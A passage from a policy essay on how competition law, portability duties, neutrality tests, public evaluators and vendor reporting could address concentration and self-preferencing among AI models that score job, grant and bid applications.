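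The same law could apply to a dominant evaluator that gave higher scores to leak-detection software built on its provider's model. The Commission would have to show that the provider was dominant and that the scores harmed competition, but not that the provider intended the higher scores. The OECD warns that systems which optimise their own behaviour make it harder to establish who is liable, and discusses audits and transparency as ways to help.

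These competition rules are a poor fit for an AI evaluator's preference for a particular model's prose. An applicant who writes with provider A's model is A's customer, not one of its products, so the connection to A's market power is indirect. Pagan and colleagues found that a DeepSeek evaluator favours letters written by OpenAI's models. That preference helps a competitor of DeepSeek, and no competition rule forbids it.

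#### Bundling

Bundling cases are a closer precedent for the software suite that could tie a city to one provider. In 2020 Slack, which makes workplace messaging software, complained to the Commission that Microsoft had tied its Teams product to Office. In 2025 Microsoft made binding commitments to sell Office without Teams at a lower price. A similar remedy could require a dominant supplier to sell its bid portal without the evaluator, and to let other companies' evaluators connect to the portal. This would address the fifth link, but it might have little effect if most cities still took the complete package for convenience.

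#### Rules for gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on designated "gatekeepers", very large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers, and the Commission doesn't have to prove abuse first. However, the Act covers only listed types of service, such as search engines, social networks and cloud computing, and the list has no entry for AI models. Its ban on self-preferencing concerns how prominently a service displays or ranks offers to its users, so it probably wouldn't cover a city's internal list of bid scores.

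A jobs platform comes closer to falling under the ban. The Commission has designated Microsoft as a gatekeeper for LinkedIn, in the category of social networks. The ban might apply if LinkedIn ranked Microsoft's own recruitment services above those of competitors, but it would not obviously apply if LinkedIn ranked job seekers higher because they had used Microsoft's writing tool.

The UK's regime is more flexible. Under a 2024 law, the Competition and Markets Authority can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then write conduct requirements for it, such as a duty not to favour its own products. When the authority designated Google for search in October 2025, it included the AI summaries in search results but left out the Gemini assistant. To regulate an evaluator, it would first have to show that the provider had substantial and entrenched market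 power in evaluation.

No authority is publicly known to have applied any of these rules to an AI model that scores applications. Such a case would also be hard to bring today, because several providers compete and the lead changes often.

### Changing how the market works

#### Portability and shared interfaces

A portability duty would let a city take its prompts, past scores and records of human decisions to another provider. A March 2026 draft of the GSA clause included such a duty and required open data formats and interfaces, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. A shared interface would also let the city replace A's model with B's without rebuilding its software.

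These measures lower the switching cost, but the city would still have to validate B's scores, so it would also need the right to keep using A's model for a few months.

If freelancers could take their ratings from one jobs platform to another, the largest platform would lose much of its network effect. But a bad result could then follow them everywhere, as game scores did at pymetrics. Letting applicants choose what to transfer might not solve this, because employers could assume that anyone who withheld a record had something to hide.

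#### Neutrality and separation

A neutrality duty would forbid an evaluator from favouring its provider's products or text. Regulators could test compliance by comparing the scores an evaluator gives to letters written by its own model with the scores other evaluators give to the same letters. If the largest permitted difference were 0.1 points out of ten, the combined test by Pagan and colleagues suggests that DeepSeek V4 Flash would have failed, with a difference of 0.12, and GPT-5-mini would have passed, with 0.07. An evaluator that strongly favoured a competitor's prose would also pass. A broader duty to treat all writer models equally would prohibit that too, but it might penalise evaluators for correctly giving better letters higher scores.

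A narrower rule would apply only when the provider has a stake in the result. The FAR has long prohibited agencies from hiring a contractor to evaluate its own or a competitor's offers unless there are safeguards. Agencies could apply the same principle to software and use a different company's model whenever A bids, supplies a bidder or competes with one. It is unclear whether selling access to a model counts as an evaluation service under the existing rule. The main difficulty would be finding a provider with no stake in a large AI contract.

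Governments could also legally require the drafting tool to be separate from the evaluator, as Pagan and colleagues advise employers to do voluntarily. This would weaken the third link. But applicants can write with any general chatbot, so separating two products on one platform would not stop them from using the evaluator's model. It also would not remove the preferences that evaluators share.

#### A public evaluator

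A government could build or commission an open evaluator and offer it to cities and funders. Researchers could inspect it, no company could withdraw it, and its owner would have no writing tool to sell. This would address the second and fifth links.

It would also strengthen the first link. If every public body used the same evaluator, a mistake about the sensor company would recur in every tender, as it would with a private monopoly. Applicants could download the model and rewrite a bid until it scored well, which would favour those with the most time and computing power. A government could also tune the evaluator to suit its politics, a more direct form of the pressure that critics of the GSA clause fear.

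Certification could have a similar effect even with many providers. If every evaluator has to pass the same test, their makers will train them to pass it, and the models may become more alike. It might be safer for governments to maintain a large set of test applications with trusted human judgements, keep part of it secret, and let institutions choose among different models.

#### Monitoring and access for researchers

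Regulators cannot tell whether many institutions share an evaluator unless vendors report which models they use. Suppose ten screening vendors each handle 10 percent of applications, so the chance that two randomly chosen applications go to the same vendor is 10 percent. If seven of the vendors use A's model and three use B's, the chance that the same model evaluates both applications is 58 percent (0.7² + 0.3²), and a regulator that counted only vendors would miss this concentration.

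Vendors could tell a regulator, in confidence, which underlying model they use and how many applications it scores. This would provide the missing evidence for the first link at fairly low cost. Vendors would probably object that their choice of model is a trade secret, and the reports would need frequent updates because models change often.

Researchers can't measure systemic rejection from market shares alone. They have to follow the same applicant across several institutions, which Bommasani and colleagues could do only because they obtained pymetrics's records. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that an employer remains responsible for a tool it may be unable to inspect, and recommends public research capacity that doesn't depend on the companies under study. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request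 data from very large platforms, but no comparable right covers the ordinary vendors that screen job applicants. The main objection to creating one is privacy, since job histories can identify people even after researchers remove the names.

### Should governments act now or wait?

Governments could reasonably wait to regulate, because the market is changing quickly. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's business customers within six months, and a model's biases can change from one version to the next. A detailed rule written for today's models could be out of date before it took effect.

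Early rules could also help the largest companies. A cloud-based AI product normally needs a federal security authorisation before US agencies can use it, which JD Supra describes as an initial barrier to entry. Requiring further audits and reports would raise that barrier, mostly for small providers. Regulation could also discourage useful competition that AI makes possible. The OECD finds that AI can lower the cost of comparing suppliers and help small firms enter markets that once required large teams.

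Stucke and Ezrachi argue that regulators should act early because keeping a market open to competition is far easier than reopening it. Many competition officials have told them that their agencies missed or underestimated the forces that made today's technology giants dominant. Cases are also slow. The European Commission opened its investigation of Google's shopping service in 2010, almost 14 years before the final judgment. But network effects seem to be weaker in the market for evaluators than they were in Google's markets, so the comparison may overstate the danger of waiting.

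Whether regulators should act early depends on how likely the market is to tip to one provider and how well early rules would prevent it. Suppose that reopening a market costs ten times as much as adopting early rules. If the rules always prevented tipping, they would be worth their cost whenever the chance of tipping exceeded 10 percent. If they worked only half the time, the chance would have to exceed 20 percent. If they drove out small providers and made tipping more likely, they would not be worth adopting even if they cost nothing.

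This favours measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as portability terms in contracts and confidential reports on which models vendors use. A city can change its contract terms at the next tender, but a law forbidding companies to sell both writer models and evaluators would be much harder to undo. Governments could also use these reports to judge when stronger rules are justified, for example if one model began to score most of the applications in a profession.

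The argument for waiting applies mainly to rules meant to stop one provider from dominating. Wrongful rejections by a gatekeeping evaluator can harm applicants in a competitive market too. When CRANE's AI rejected half of its proposals, those applicants needed a person to review their proposals, whether or not one provider comes to dominate the market for evaluators.
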